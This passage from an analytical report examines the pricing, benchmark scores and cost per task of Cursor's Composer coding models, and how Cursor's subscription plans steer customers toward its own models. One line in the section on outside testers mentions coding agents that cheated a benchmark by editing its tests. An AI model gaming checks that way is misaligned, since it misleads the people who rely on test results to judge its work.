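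A company that sells at a loss to attract customers usually raises its prices later. Cursor doubled the price of the fast version when it released Composer 2.5 in May, though the new model had the same base and its running cost probably had not doubled. But the fast price was already well above the measured costs, so the increase looks more like an attempt to widen the margin than the end of a subsidy. Constantin (2026), in *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond*, reported in July that higher prices were driving business customers away from Cursor. Composer's standard token price had not changed, so those increases must have been elsewhere in Cursor's pricing.

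The case for a subsidy is stronger for subscriptions, because a plan can lose money if it includes more use than the fee covers, even when per-token prices are above cost. In July 2026, Cursor launched a plan in India for ₹649 a month, about $7. Popa (2026), in *Cursor's $7 India plan runs on its own AI models*, explains that Cursor could charge a third of the Pro price because the plan didn't use OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. At standard Composer prices, $7 buys about 29 million tokens in Cursor's usual mix. A low running cost makes such a plan easier to offer, but Cursor might also accept losses to enter a large market, so the plan is weak evidence either way.

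Large margins on rival models could explain part of the price gap even if Composer 2 is cheap to run. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Cassano attributed the roughly tenfold price gap with Opus to specialisation, which he said let Cursor serve a smaller model. The technical report describes Composer 2 as "likely smaller" than proprietary models of similar ability. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the sizes of their models, so the size comparison is only a reasonable guess.

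The technical report also compares Composer 2's cost to serve with the prices of rival models, which include profit, so Composer 2 looks more efficient than it would in a comparison of costs. If Alderson is right that Anthropic's running costs are about a tenth of its list prices, Opus 4.6 cost Anthropic around $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, the same as Composer 2's price. On the SemiAnalysis figures for 50 tokens a second, a model like Composer 2 costs between a fifth and a third of its list price to run. Opus would then cost about three to five times as much to run as Composer 2, and Anthropic's larger margin would account for the rest of the tenfold price difference.

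## How well Composer 2 works and what a finished task costs

Most of the evidence about how well Composer 2 works comes from Cursor, and much of that comes from CursorBench, a private test the company built from its engineers' coding sessions.

### What CursorBench asks of a model

Each task starts with a copy of a project and a request like the ones engineers type. The model then works in Cursor's harness, as it would for a customer. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the median request is 390 characters, or about 65 words, but the median solution changes 181 lines of code. Median requests on public tests run from 1,185 to 3,055 characters. The median solution is 7 to 10 lines on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual, two public tests in which agents fix reported bugs in open-source projects.

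In one task, an engineer complains that a program reports failure after three attempts, although the second and third attempts succeeded. The engineer points to about 35 lines of code, mentions the server logs, and asks for a fix. The logs contain unrelated warnings. The fault is in a separate tool that translates the code into an older form of JavaScript. The translated program doesn't clear the error from the first attempt, so the error comes back after a later attempt succeeds.

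Other requests are even shorter. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, an article about how Cursor tests models, describes a task that consists of a crash report and the word "fix". In another task, the user blames the wrong part of the program, which tests whether the model will challenge the user or follow the mistake.

Cursor runs the whole test several times and averages the results. It also records the cost, the time and the number of tokens the model writes. Smaller tests cover behaviour that a correctness score doesn't measure, such as whether the model leaves the code unchanged when the user only asks a question.

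Cursor replaces the tasks as models improve. The average task in the third version, which Cursor used for Composer 2's release, involved changing more than twice as many files and lines as the average task in the first.

### Cursor's case against public tests, and the case against Cursor's

Cursor argues that public tests are a poor guide to which model programmers will find useful. Many consist of small bug fixes. Terminal-Bench, which tests agents that work by typing commands, is more varied but includes puzzles such as finding chess moves. Public tests also tend to use long, exact instructions and accept only a narrow set of solutions, while a real request is often vague and has several good answers. They mostly check whether the code works, and don't measure how readable it is or how long the user had to wait.

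Cursor also complains that the answers to public tests leak, because the tests use public code that ends up in training data. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified after it found that leading models could reproduce the official fixes from memory. Scores on that test had also bunched together. Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 got 73.3% and GPT-5 got 74.9%, although the two were further apart on broader tests.

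Like Cursor, Cognition, which makes a competing coding agent, complained about over-detailed prompts when it released its own test. According to *Introducing FrontierCode*, the test's task descriptions are about a third as long as those of SWE-Bench Pro, another public test.

But Cursor wrote CursorBench and sells one of the models it ranks. It keeps the tasks private, which prevents leaks but also prevents anyone else from checking the results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes CursorBench scores but takes them from Cursor's leaderboard.

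Cursor also trained Composer 2 in the same harness, with the same tools, on tasks chosen to resemble its customers' requests. Even if the training data included no test tasks, this gave Composer 2 an advantage over rivals that had not been trained this way. The advantage is real for someone choosing a model to use inside Cursor, so the score should reflect it, but it biases the result in Composer 2's favour when the question is whether it is as good a programmer as Claude Opus 4.6.

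Cursor has acknowledged a similar problem with another model. According to LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026), which archives the leaderboard, Cursor marked Grok 4.5's scores with a warning that the model's training data gave it an advantage. The archived Composer scores have no such warning.

One reason to take the test seriously is that Composer doesn't win it. Composer would probably have scored better if Cursor had rigged the test for marketing. GPT-5.4 scored higher than Composer 2 in March, and by July an Anthropic model led Cursor's best Composer model by almost ten points.

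### The March 2026 scores

The table gives the percentages from Cursor's technical report. The "maker" columns give the scores that each rival's developer reported, where Cursor listed them.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Maker's figure | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Maker's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | not listed | 66.5 | 75.1 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | | 61.7 | |
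| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 77.8 | 58.0 | 65.4 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | | 47.9 | |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 73.0 | 47.3 | 50.8 |

Composer 2 was a large improvement on Composer 1.5, which was only a month old, and came close to the leading models on all three tests. Whether it beat Opus 4.6 depends on the test and on whose figures you use.

On Terminal-Bench, Cursor gave Opus 4.6 a score of 58.0, taken from the test's official leaderboard, where the model ran in Claude Code. This put Composer 2 ahead by 3.7 points, and VentureBeat reported that order when Composer 2 came out. Anthropic's own figure of 65.4 puts Opus ahead by the same margin. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks, so the gap in either case is about three tasks.

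Cursor was more generous to rival models in its launch announcement than in its technical report. According to a footnote, the announcement used the higher of the leaderboard score and the score from Cursor's own run. This gave GPT-5.4 a score of 75.1, 13.4 points more than Composer 2. In Cursor's harness, GPT-5.4 scored 66.5, a lead of 4.8 points. The score was lower partly because OpenAI's safety filters refused five of the tasks and Cursor counted them as failures. Those tasks are worth at most 5.6 points, so they can't explain the whole 8.6-point difference.

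The makers' figures matter most for Kimi K2.5, Composer 2's base model, because they change the estimate of how much Cursor's training improved it. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 beat Kimi by 8.6 points in Cursor's runs, but the gain is only 0.7 points using Moonshot's own score of 73.0 for Kimi. On Terminal-Bench, using Moonshot's score reduces the gain from 14.4 points to 10.9.

Different harnesses and instructions probably account for much of this. For SWE-bench, Cursor added only a short line asking the model to solve the issue, without advice on writing or running tests. A developer testing its own model can choose the setup that suits that model best. But GLM-5, another Chinese open-weight model, scored 59.6 on Terminal-Bench in Cursor's harness, higher than the 56.2 its developer reported.

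Composer 2's advantage over Kimi is 25 points on CursorBench, 11 to 14 on Terminal-Bench, and 1 to 9 on SWE-bench Multilingual. It is largest on CursorBench, the test closest to Composer's training. Cursor would say that the training was meant to help with this kind of work, and that a test made of short bug fixes doesn't measure how well a model responds to vague requests. A sceptic would say that Composer adapted to Cursor's harness. The scores fit both explanations, and both are probably partly right.

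### What outside testers found

The best independent evidence comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its Coding Agent Index scores agents (a model together with its harness) on three sets of tasks. In May 2026, Composer 2 scored 48 on the index and the newly released Composer 2.5 scored 62.

| Test | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA (writing code) | 12% | 47% |
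| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (working in a terminal) | 64% | 66% |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA (questions about a codebase) | 69% | 72% |
| Index (average of the three) | 48 | 62 |

The outside Terminal-Bench score of 64% is slightly higher than the 61.7% Cursor reported, which suggests Cursor was honest about its result. The 12% score on hard coding problems is far below the score of about 47% that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 got at its highest setting. Artificial Analysis said Composer 2.5 belonged among the leading coding models, which had not been clear for earlier releases.

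Nearly all of the 14-point difference between Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 comes from this one set of problems. On the other two sets, Composer 2.5 was only 2 or 3 points better. Composer 2 seems to have been a good model for ordinary work that failed badly on hard programming problems, but one set of tasks is limited evidence. Artificial Analysis dropped that set from the index a month later, according to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*.

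Artificial Analysis has changed the index a lot since May. In July it stopped giving partial credit for answers about a codebase. Composer 2's 69% included partial credit, so it doesn't mean 69% of its answers were completely right. In August it began giving zero to attempts that cheated, for example by editing the tests. By November 2026 it had replaced or revised all three sets of tasks. The scores of 48 and 62 can be compared with other scores from May but not with current ones.

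The choice of harness affected the leading models too. DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* noted that Composer 2.5 beat Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 when those models ran in Cursor's command-line tool, but that both beat it when they ran at their highest settings in their makers' own tools. A customer who compares models only inside Cursor may therefore be comparing Composer at its best with rivals that perform better elsewhere.

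### Dollars per task

In March, Cursor published a chart of each model's score against its median cost per CursorBench task. Composer 2 cost about as much as small models, or large ones set to low effort. Many models have an effort setting, which controls how much they think before acting. Cursor published a full table of average costs for a later version of the test, CursorBench 3.1. These are the scores and costs Cursor listed at the start of July 2026 for Composer and some of its rivals. Fable 5 was Anthropic's most capable model in the table.

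| Model and effort setting | Score | Cost per task | Multiple of Composer 2's cost | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 Max | 72.9% | $18.02 | 32 | 76 |
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% | $0.55 | 1.0 | 37 |
| GPT-5.5 High | 62.6% | $3.59 | 6.4 | 40 |
| GPT-5.5 Medium | 59.2% | $2.22 | 4.0 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 Medium | 52.7% | $2.93 | 5.2 | 41 |
| Composer 2 | 52.2% | $0.56 | 1 | 40 |
| GPT-5.5 Low | 48.8% | $1.19 | 2.1 | 24 |
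| Kimi K2.5 | 31.9% | $0.87 | 1.6 | 30 |

Opus 4.7 Medium scored almost the same as Composer 2 and cost about five times as much. GPT-5.5 Low scored slightly lower than Composer 2 and cost about twice as much. Interpolating linearly between GPT-5.5 Low and Medium gives a cost of about $1.53 for Composer 2's score, or 2.7 times what Composer 2 cost. For work of similar quality, the other models therefore cost roughly two to five times as much as Composer 2, well short of the tenfold difference in list prices.

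Most of the shortfall against Opus comes from cached tokens, which Composer discounts less than Opus does. The fivefold difference per task is close to the 4.6-fold difference calculated earlier for Cursor's usual mix of tokens. GPT-5.5 Low saved money by finishing in 24 steps instead of 40, so the harness had to resend the conversation fewer times.

Composer 2.5, the next model, scored 11 points more than Composer 2 at about the same cost per task. Among rivals with similar scores, GPT-5.5 High cost 6.5 times as much as Composer 2.5, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at its highest setting cost almost 14 times as much, at $7.59 a task for a score of 63.8%. Composer 2.5 therefore delivered the tenfold saving that Composer 2's list price had suggested, at least against Anthropic.

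Composer 2 also cost less per task than its base model, Kimi K2.5, even though Kimi took fewer steps. But Kimi's figure of about 87 cents a task looks too high. At Moonshot's price, output accounted for only about 3 cents. If the other 84 cents had paid for cached tokens at $0.10 per million, each of the 30 steps would have averaged 280,000 tokens, more than Composer 2 can take in at once. Cursor probably ran Kimi with little caching, or charged more for it than Moonshot did.

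Cursor warns that small differences in score may be due to chance, so the half-point gap between Composer 2 and Opus 4.7 Medium isn't meaningful. The 20-point gap between Composer 2 and Fable 5 Max is clearly large enough to be a real difference.

### Why Composer 2's score fell from 61.3% to 52.2%

Composer 2 did not get worse between March and July; Cursor changed its benchmark, CursorBench. Version 3.0 consisted of editing, restructuring and bug-fixing tasks. Version 3.1 added problems about understanding a codebase, finding bugs, planning and reviewing code, and Cursor also changed how it graded some of the editing tasks. On its product page, Cursor labels the new version "harder tasks".

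Kimi K2.5's score also fell between the two versions, from 36.0% to 31.9%. That is a relative drop of 11%, compared with 15% for Composer 2, so most of Composer 2's drop probably came from the change in the test. Composer 2 may also have been a little weaker on the new kinds of task, but the published scores don't separate those tasks from the rest.

Composer 2.5 scored 11 points higher than Composer 2 on the same version of the test. The improvement looks much smaller when comparing Composer 2's 61.3% in March with Composer 2.5's 63.2% in July, because those scores come from different versions.

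### Where the 56 cents goes

Cursor's table lists 14,163 tokens per task for Composer 2. That count must leave out input, and it probably covers only the tokens the model wrote, although Cursor doesn't label it that way. If it included every token the model read and wrote, the $0.56 cost per task would work out to about $40 per million tokens, more than five times the highest price Cursor charged for Composer 2. The cost column does include input, cached tokens and cache writes.

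The table also doesn't specify whether it uses standard or fast prices, but it almost certainly uses standard ones. Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 produced about the same amount of output, took about the same number of steps, and cost almost exactly the same per task. Their standard prices are identical, but Composer 2.5's fast version costs twice as much as Composer 2's for both input and output, so at fast prices Composer 2.5 should have been clearly more expensive per task.

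At $2.50 per million, 14,163 output tokens cost 3.5 cents, so the other 52 cents must be for input. For example, if the harness makes one call at each of the 40 steps, and the conversation starts at 20,000 tokens and grows by a fixed amount per step, it would have to reach about 103,000 tokens by the end for the input to cost 52 cents.

| Composer 2, one average task | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
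|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 14,163 | $2.50 | $0.04 |
| New input | about 103,000 | $0.50 | $0.05 |
| Cached input | about 2.36 million | $0.20 | $0.47 |
| Total | about 2.48 million | | $0.56 |

The starting size of 20,000 tokens is a guess, but the result is realistic. The conversation grows by about 2,100 tokens a step and stays well within Composer 2's limit. The average price is 23 cents per million tokens, close to the 24 cents calculated earlier from Cursor's overall usage.

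Cached input makes up about 84% of this bill, and output only 6%. The average task would have cost more than 52 cents even if Cursor had charged nothing for output, but about 21 cents if it had matched the 90% discount that Anthropic and OpenAI gave on cached tokens.

The same tokens cost about $1.09 at the prices of Composer 2 Fast, the default setting. That leaves almost no saving over GPT-5.5 Low, which cost $1.19. A similar calculation for Composer 2.5 Fast gives about $1.70 a task, which is three times the figure in Cursor's table but still about half the cost of GPT-5.5 High for a similar score.

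### A task for seven cents?

Artificial Analysis reported a much lower cost for Composer 2.5, at $0.07 a task for the standard version and $0.44 for the fast one. The two higher-scoring agents cost $4.10 and $4.82 a task. This led to the headline claim that Composer was 10 to 60 times cheaper, which Cursor quotes on its product page.

The seven-cent figure is probably too low. Amplifying, a site that compares the costs of coding tools, lists Artificial Analysis's figures from 9 June with total token counts. Composer 2.5 used 1.4 million tokens per task, and the fast version used 1.6 million. Even if all those tokens had been cached, the cheapest kind, a task would have cost $0.28 at Cursor's prices, or $0.80 with the fast version.

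The cost ratio between the two versions is also suspicious. The fast version cost six times as much per task. Its input and output prices are six times as high, but its cached tokens cost only 2.5 times as much, so a bill made up mostly of cached tokens should have been only three or four times as high. If cached tokens were free, a task with 100,000 new input tokens and 8,000 output tokens would cost $0.07 on the standard version and $0.42 on the fast one, almost exactly what Artificial Analysis reported. The calculation seems to have left out the charge for cached tokens.

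At the average prices for Cursor's mix of tokens, the standard version would instead cost about $0.34 a task and the fast version about $1.33. If the rivals' costs are right, the agents ranked above Composer 2.5 cost 12 to 14 times as much as its standard version and 3 to 4 times as much as its default fast version. That is still a big saving, and it fits Cursor's own table much better. Artificial Analysis revised its cost calculation in November 2026 and now uses live measurements of how often each model's input is cached.

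There is no comparable outside figure for Composer 2, because Artificial Analysis's announcement gives its score but not its cost per task.

### How quickly rivals caught up

Composer 2.5 scored respectably on public tests. Cursor reported that the model scored 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual, between GPT-5.5 (77.8%) and Opus 4.7 (80.5%). On Terminal-Bench it scored 69.3%, level with Opus 4.7 but far behind GPT-5.5 (82.7%).

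Composer's cost advantage didn't last. Cursor released two more versions of CursorBench over the summer, and LLMReference saved the results. Both sets of results include Composer 2.5 but not Composer 2. The table compares Composer 2.5 with the OpenAI and Anthropic models that had similar scores.

| CursorBench version | Composer 2.5 | Similar OpenAI model | Similar Anthropic model |
|---|---|---|---|
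| 3.1, early July 2026 | 63.2% at $0.55 | GPT-5.5 High, 62.6% at $3.59 | Opus 4.8 Max, 63.8% at $7.59 |
| 3.2, mid-July 2026 | 56.1% at $0.44 | GPT-5.6 Luna High, 56.8% at $0.82 | Opus 4.8 Medium, 56.1% at $2.81 |
| 4.0, September 2026 | 27.7% at $0.68 | GPT-5.6 Terra Medium, 27.6% at $0.64 | Sonnet 5 Medium, 28.0% at $2.31 |

In early July, OpenAI's nearest equivalent cost 6.5 times as much as Composer 2.5. By September the nearest one, GPT-5.6 Terra Medium, cost about the same as Composer 2.5, and GPT-5.6 Luna High scored slightly higher (29.4%) for $0.25 per task. Luna High's cost per task fell by 70% between the last two versions even though it took more steps, so OpenAI had presumably cut its price. Anthropic's equivalents still cost 3.4 times as much as Composer 2.5, down from almost 14 times.

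Composer 2.5's score fell to 27.7%, again mostly because the tasks were harder. But it also fell further behind the best models. In July, it was within ten points of the leader. In November, it scored less than half as much as the leader on version 4.0, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 60.4% at $9.22 a task. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 60.0% at $32.79 a task.

Scores can change for reasons unrelated to the model, even on the same version of the test. Cursor attributed part of Fable 5.2's score to improvements in its prompts and harness, so older models in the same table might also have scored higher if Cursor had retested them.

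### Failed attempts and the time to check them

The cost per task is the cost of one attempt, whether or not it succeeds. Composer 2 scored 52.2%, so on roughly half of the tasks a customer would have paid the 56 cents and still not had working code. Someone also has to read the result to find out whether it works, and their time, which none of these tables includes, can easily cost more than the tokens.

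If a model succeeds with probability *p*, and each attempt costs *c* to run and *r* to check, the expected cost of a finished task is (*c* + *r*)/*p*. The next table applies this formula to the July scores, treating each score as *p*.

| Model | Checking is free | Checking costs $10 | Checking costs $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | $0.87 | $17 | $80 |
| Composer 2 | $1.07 | $20 | $97 |
| GPT-5.5 Medium | $3.75 | $21 | $88 |
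| Opus 4.7 Medium | $5.56 | $25 | $100 |
| Fable 5 Max | $24.72 | $38 | $93 |

If checking is free, Composer 2 is 23 times cheaper than Fable 5 Max per finished task. If checking costs $50 an attempt, Fable 5 Max is slightly cheaper because it needs fewer attempts. When a developer who costs $60 an hour does the checking, GPT-5.5 Medium becomes cheaper than Composer 2 once a check takes more than about 12 minutes, and Fable 5 Max does once it takes more than about 43. A 181-line change could plausibly take that long to check. Composer 2.5 is the cheapest in every column because it combines a low price with a fairly high score.

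The formula assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. In practice, a model that gets a problem wrong will often get it wrong again, and the developer will switch to a better one. Starting with Composer 2 and moving to Fable 5 Max after a failure would cost an average of about $9 in tokens per task, half as much as using Fable from the start. But nearly half the tasks would need an extra check, so this approach saves money only if a check costs less than about $18.

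No source gives measured checking times for Composer, so these numbers only show how sensitive the comparison is to checking time. But a customer in the Cursor forum thread *Where can we find CursorBench perf data?* wrote that reviewing code was the bottleneck in their work with agents. In December 2026, Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, described verification as the biggest emerging bottleneck in AI-assisted programming generally.

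Composer also does well on waiting time. DeepLearning.AI's article reports that in Artificial Analysis's tests, Opus 4.8 at its highest setting in Claude Code took an average of 17.7 minutes a task, 11 minutes longer than Composer 2.5 Fast. At the same hourly rate, those 11 minutes cost $11 if a developer sits and waits, which is more than the whole token bill for most of the models in Cursor's July table. They cost very little if the developer does something else while the agent runs.

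## How Cursor's subscriptions favour its own models

Composer saves Cursor money only when customers use it instead of a model that Cursor has to buy. Many customers had settled habits. Cursor reported in July 2026 that about 60% of developers using Cursor did most of their work with a single model. Over the year, Cursor changed its subscriptions to make its own models the cheapest choice and often the default.

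### Separate allowances

In February 2026, Cursor's *Pricing* page promised Pro subscribers $20 worth of agent use at the models' list prices, plus an unspecified bonus. By the time Composer 2 came out in March, individual plans had two monthly allowances, which Cursor called pools, one for third-party models and the other for Composer and Auto.

Cursor published the size of only the third-party pool. In the forum thread *Question about First-party models pool limits*, an employee confirmed that more expensive plans had a larger pool for Cursor's own models, but said the company did not publish the multiples. The plans page described this pool only as "generous included usage". Customers estimated its size from their own accounts.

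| Plan | Monthly fee | Third-party pool, at list price | Own-model pool, at list price (customers' estimates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 | $20 | about $200 |
| Pro+ | $60 | $70 | about $400 |
| Ultra | $200 | $400 | about $1,000 |

The estimates for Pro and Pro+ come from a customer in *How much usage is available on the $200 subscription?*. The Ultra figure is based on another customer there, who had used $759 worth and still had 23% of the pool left. CodeJam's June 2026 blog post *How much is Composer 2.5 subsidized in Cursor?* also estimated that Pro gave about ten times its price in Composer use. These are individual reports, but they agree fairly well.

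The next table shows what a $20 Pro plan bought at March prices. It is based on Cursor's usual mix of tokens and the twenty-call job from earlier in the report, which takes 780,000 tokens.

| Model | Allowance | Tokens | Twenty-call jobs a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $20 | 18 million | 23 |
| GPT-5.4 | $20 | 36 million | 47 |
| Composer 2 Fast | about $200 | 400 million | 510 |
| Composer 2 | about $200 | 830 million | 1,070 |

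A Pro customer could run about one such job every working day with Opus, or nearly fifty with standard Composer. Composer's lower price accounts for a factor of 4.6 in that difference, and the larger allowance accounts for a factor of ten.

Cursor can still lose money on an allowance this large. If Composer costs between a fifth and a third of its list price to run, as estimated earlier, a Pro customer who used the whole $200 would cost Cursor $40 to $67, against a $20 fee. Cursor would break even at $60 to $100 worth of use. These figures are rough because the running-cost estimate comes from tests with little caching.

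In *Composer 2.5 availability on Pro*, another forum user told FelixV that someone on the $60 plan had used nearly 2 billion Composer 2.5 tokens, worth $400, without touching the third-party pool. On the same assumptions, that usage cost Cursor $80 to $133.

The rules for drawing on the pools also favoured Composer. A customer who exhausted the own-model pool could keep using Composer from the third-party pool, but could not use leftover allowance in the own-model pool for Claude, as an employee explained in *Does Composer 2.5 fall back to API usage after Auto + Composer*. An Ultra customer reported in *Cursor no longer allow to go above 100% usage?* that Cursor had automatically switched them to Composer 2 when they reached their limit.

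Cursor extended the separate pools to its Teams plan in June (Cursor, *Improvements to Teams Pricing*, 2026). Until then, Teams customers used one shared allowance for everything.

### What Auto does and what users can see

According to a Cursor employee in *How do the Auto / Cursor 1.5 tokens work?*, Auto mode charged fixed rates whichever model it chose: $1.25 per million input tokens, $0.25 per million cached tokens and $6 per million output tokens. With Cursor's usual mix of tokens, these rates average $0.38 per million, about 60% more than standard Composer 2 and about a quarter less than Composer 2 Fast.

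Fixed rates gave Cursor a strong reason to choose its own model. When Auto sent a request to Opus 4.6, Cursor paid Anthropic about $1.11 per million tokens but deducted $0.38 from the customer's allowance. Running Composer 2 instead probably cost Cursor less than $0.10 per million tokens.

Customers using Auto could not see which model Cursor had chosen. A Cursor employee told forum user thddrew that Auto might use leading models but did not guarantee any particular one. Hiding a model in personal settings did not stop Auto from using it, although team administrators could block models. CodeJam suspected that Auto often used Composer 2.5. If so, customers would save money by selecting standard Composer directly.

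Auto was once unlimited. Annual customers who subscribed before 15 September 2025 kept unlimited Auto until renewal, while Cursor counted other customers' Auto use against their allowance. One Pro+ customer wrote in *Cursor Auto affecting usage %* that Auto did not affect their usage figure in their first month, but began to when their second month started on 21 March 2026, two days after Composer 2's release.

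On 22 July, Cursor added two modes, Balance and Intelligence, to Auto for Teams and Enterprise customers. The old version became Cost mode. In the new modes, Cursor Router examines each request and picks a model, and Cursor charges that model's rate. According to Cursor's documentation, the new modes cost about twice as much as Cost mode on average. Cursor also recommends keeping the chosen model's name hidden, which is the default, so that users judge the result and not the brand.

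The router starts from Cursor's own model. O'Keefe and Volkov explain in *How Cursor Router chooses the right model for the task* that it first predicts whether a request is simple and, if so, sends it to Grok, which is cheap to run. For harder requests, another model is eligible only if past results give about 75% confidence that it does better than the cheap model on that kind of task. This is a sensible way to save customers money, but it also sends close calls to a model Cursor doesn't have to buy.

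Cursor's figures suggest that customers do save money. A commit (a saved set of code changes) cost $4.63 in Balance mode and $6.76 in Intelligence mode, compared with $7.34 using only Claude Opus 4.8 and $12.69 using only Claude Fable 5. Cursor ran these comparisons itself and judged users' satisfaction by what they did next, such as moving on to another task or correcting the agent. A developer who moved on without noticing a mistake would count as satisfied.

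The launch also surprised some customers. One replied to Cursor's forum announcement that their Auto setting had changed to Balance and immediately started using their third-party allowance at full rates. They had understood Auto to mean a low, predictable price, and said they had seen no warning in the product.

### A plan without Claude or GPT

Cursor Start, the ₹649 plan for India, went further and left out all third-party models. Subscribers got Composer and Grok 4.5, with more agent requests than on the free plan. Only Pro offered Auto and extra paid usage, according to Cursor's launch post.

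India was Cursor's third-largest market, with more than three million developers. Popa reported that Simon Green, who ran Cursor's Asia-Pacific business, said the plan was sustainable and not a loss leader. Green had an interest in saying so, and Cursor did not publish how much use the plan included. The price included tax, so Cursor kept less than $7.

But the claim is plausible because Cursor controlled the size of the allowance and which models customers could use. India also had more heavy users than any other market, so including Claude in a plan at that price would have been very risky. On Start, the most a heavy user could cost Cursor was the expense of running its models for the full allowance.

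### Larger allowances for Cursor's own models

In July 2026, Cursor permanently doubled the usage pool for its own models on the Pro, Pro+, Ultra and Teams plans. An employee said in *Now Available 2x Included Usage* that the increase did not apply to Claude, GPT or Gemini. In August, Cursor announced another permanent increase for its own models. It had also run a short promotion, *10x Usage on Composer 2.5 Today Only*, in which a day's work that would normally use 7% of the pool used 0.7%.

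Cursor could have halved the price of its models instead of enlarging the pool of included usage. An employee explained in *Clarification needed* that this would have had a similar effect on included usage but would also have made extra usage cheaper. The larger pool gave subscribers more without lowering what Cursor earned from people who went over their limit.

If a $20 subscription included $200 worth of Composer, extra usage at list price cost ten times as much as usage within the plan. CodeJam therefore advised anyone who needed more than 10% extra to buy a second Pro subscription, which became even better value when the pool doubled.

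When a customer considering an annual plan asked about the "permanent" doubled allowance in *Will 2x first party be removed?*, an employee said Cursor had no plans to reduce it but could not guarantee it for the whole year.

The third-party allowance became less certain at the same time. On 24 August, Cursor removed the promise of "at least $20" of third-party use from its documentation, according to *Cursor Docs* (2026) by Tech Dev Notes, a site that tracks such changes. The new wording said only that Pro and the more expensive plans included third-party models. The same day, Cursor removed a table of each plan's included usage from a help page, according to the site's *Cursor Help* (2026). These changes made a cut to the allowance harder to spot, but they don't show that Cursor made one.

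### The X Subscription

On 12 October 2026, SpaceX's AI division combined Cursor, the Grok apps and the paid version of the social network X into one subscription. SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026) gives the prices and allowances.

| Plan | Monthly price | Own-model usage | Third-party models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | limited | not available |
| Plus | $8 | base amount | not available |
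| Premium | $30 | 4 times Plus | list price, charged separately |
| Super | $100 | 15 times Plus | list price, charged separately |
| Ultra | $200 | 50 times Plus | list price, charged separately |

The allowance covers Composer 2.5 and the Grok models. It renews every week, and any unused part doesn't carry over, so someone who programs heavily one week in four gets only a quarter of the monthly total. The $8 plan also turns fast mode off and fixes the effort setting at medium, which limits what each request can cost.

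On Premium and above, customers pay for Claude or GPT from the first request with prepaid credit. This removes the reselling loss described earlier, as the next table shows. The table assumes that Cursor pays its suppliers list price and that customers on the old plans pay for any use beyond their third-party allowance.

| Plan | Third-party use | Customer pays | Supplier receives | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
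| Old Pro, $20 | $60 | $60 | $60 | $0 |
| New Premium, $30 | $60 | $90 | $60 | $30 |
| Old Ultra, $200 | $400 | $200 | $400 | −$200 |
| New Ultra, $200 | $400 | $600 | $400 | $200 |

On the new plans, Cursor keeps the whole subscription fee however much a customer uses Claude, so heavy Claude users no longer cost it more than light ones. The fee still has to cover running Composer and Grok and the other products in the bundle.

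Auto is a partial exception. In its Cost mode, Cursor deducts usage from the weekly allowance whichever model handles the request, so Cursor would bear the expense of sending a request to Claude. But Cursor chooses the model, so it can avoid that expense.

Existing subscribers could keep their old plan, price and features. Those who used their full allowance for third-party models had the most reason to stay, so Cursor's least profitable customers were the least likely to switch. To attract others, the new plans offered at least twice as much coding with Cursor's own models as the comparable old plans.

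### Will customers accept the change?

Programmers who came to Cursor for Claude or GPT may leave, because on the new plans they pay list price for every token, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell flat-price plans. Cursor can afford to lose a customer who was using $400 worth of Claude on a $200 plan, but losing one who used Composer most of the time and Claude occasionally would hurt it more.

Cursor has not published the share of use that runs on its own models, so it is unclear how many customers fall into each group. Composer 1.5 ranked second on the platform in March. But in Vantage's *Model index*, which tracks spending on AI models, Cursor's version of Grok 4.5 accounted for only 3.0% of spending in part of August 2026, while the four leading Claude models accounted for almost 83%. The index may include companies that don't use Cursor, and a share of spending understates the use of cheap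 models, especially when a subscription covers them. Even so, businesses were clearly still spending heavily on Claude.

Some large customers were already moving to Claude Code in July, after Cursor raised their bills. One IT consultancy had paid about $200,000 a year for 800 licences. Constantin, citing The Information, reported that Cursor asked for roughly $1.5 million to renew at the same usage, then settled for $250,000. The consultancy still expected to spend at least $10 million with Anthropic that year.

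The drugmaker Sanofi and the security company Druva both faced renewal prices about five times higher than the year before. Sanofi's chief digital officer said he might not renew because Claude Code offered a better deal.

These disputes were about usage-based contracts, not The X Subscription, which did not exist yet. A few difficult negotiations are also too little evidence to estimate how many customers left. But they show the weakness in Cursor's approach, since a company that wants Claude can buy it from Anthropic. Cursor's best answer was to move routine work to cheaper models through the router, which it launched the same month, and keep Claude for hard tasks.

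Customers also complained that they could no longer see what their work cost. On 31 July, Cursor replaced dollar amounts with token counts on the usage page for individual and Teams plans, including for past usage. Bingojr (2026), in *Usage Page $$ to Token Amount?*, called the new figures useless for tracking spending. Another customer, whose team had used $30,000 worth of usage in the current billing cycle, could no longer see how much of it went to each model.

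An employee replied that the dollar amounts had confused individual customers, because their included usage was often worth more than the price of their plan. That is a fair reason for labelling included usage differently, as one customer suggested, but not for hiding the price of requests that people pay for separately. Teams administrators could still get costs through an API.

Hiding the prices also worked against Cursor's aim, because a customer who sees only token counts can't tell that a million tokens cost far less on Composer than on Opus. Cursor later directed customers, on its *Usage and limits* page, to the dashboard for the cost of each request, so it seems to have restored at least some of the missing figures.

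## What Cursor still needed from other companies

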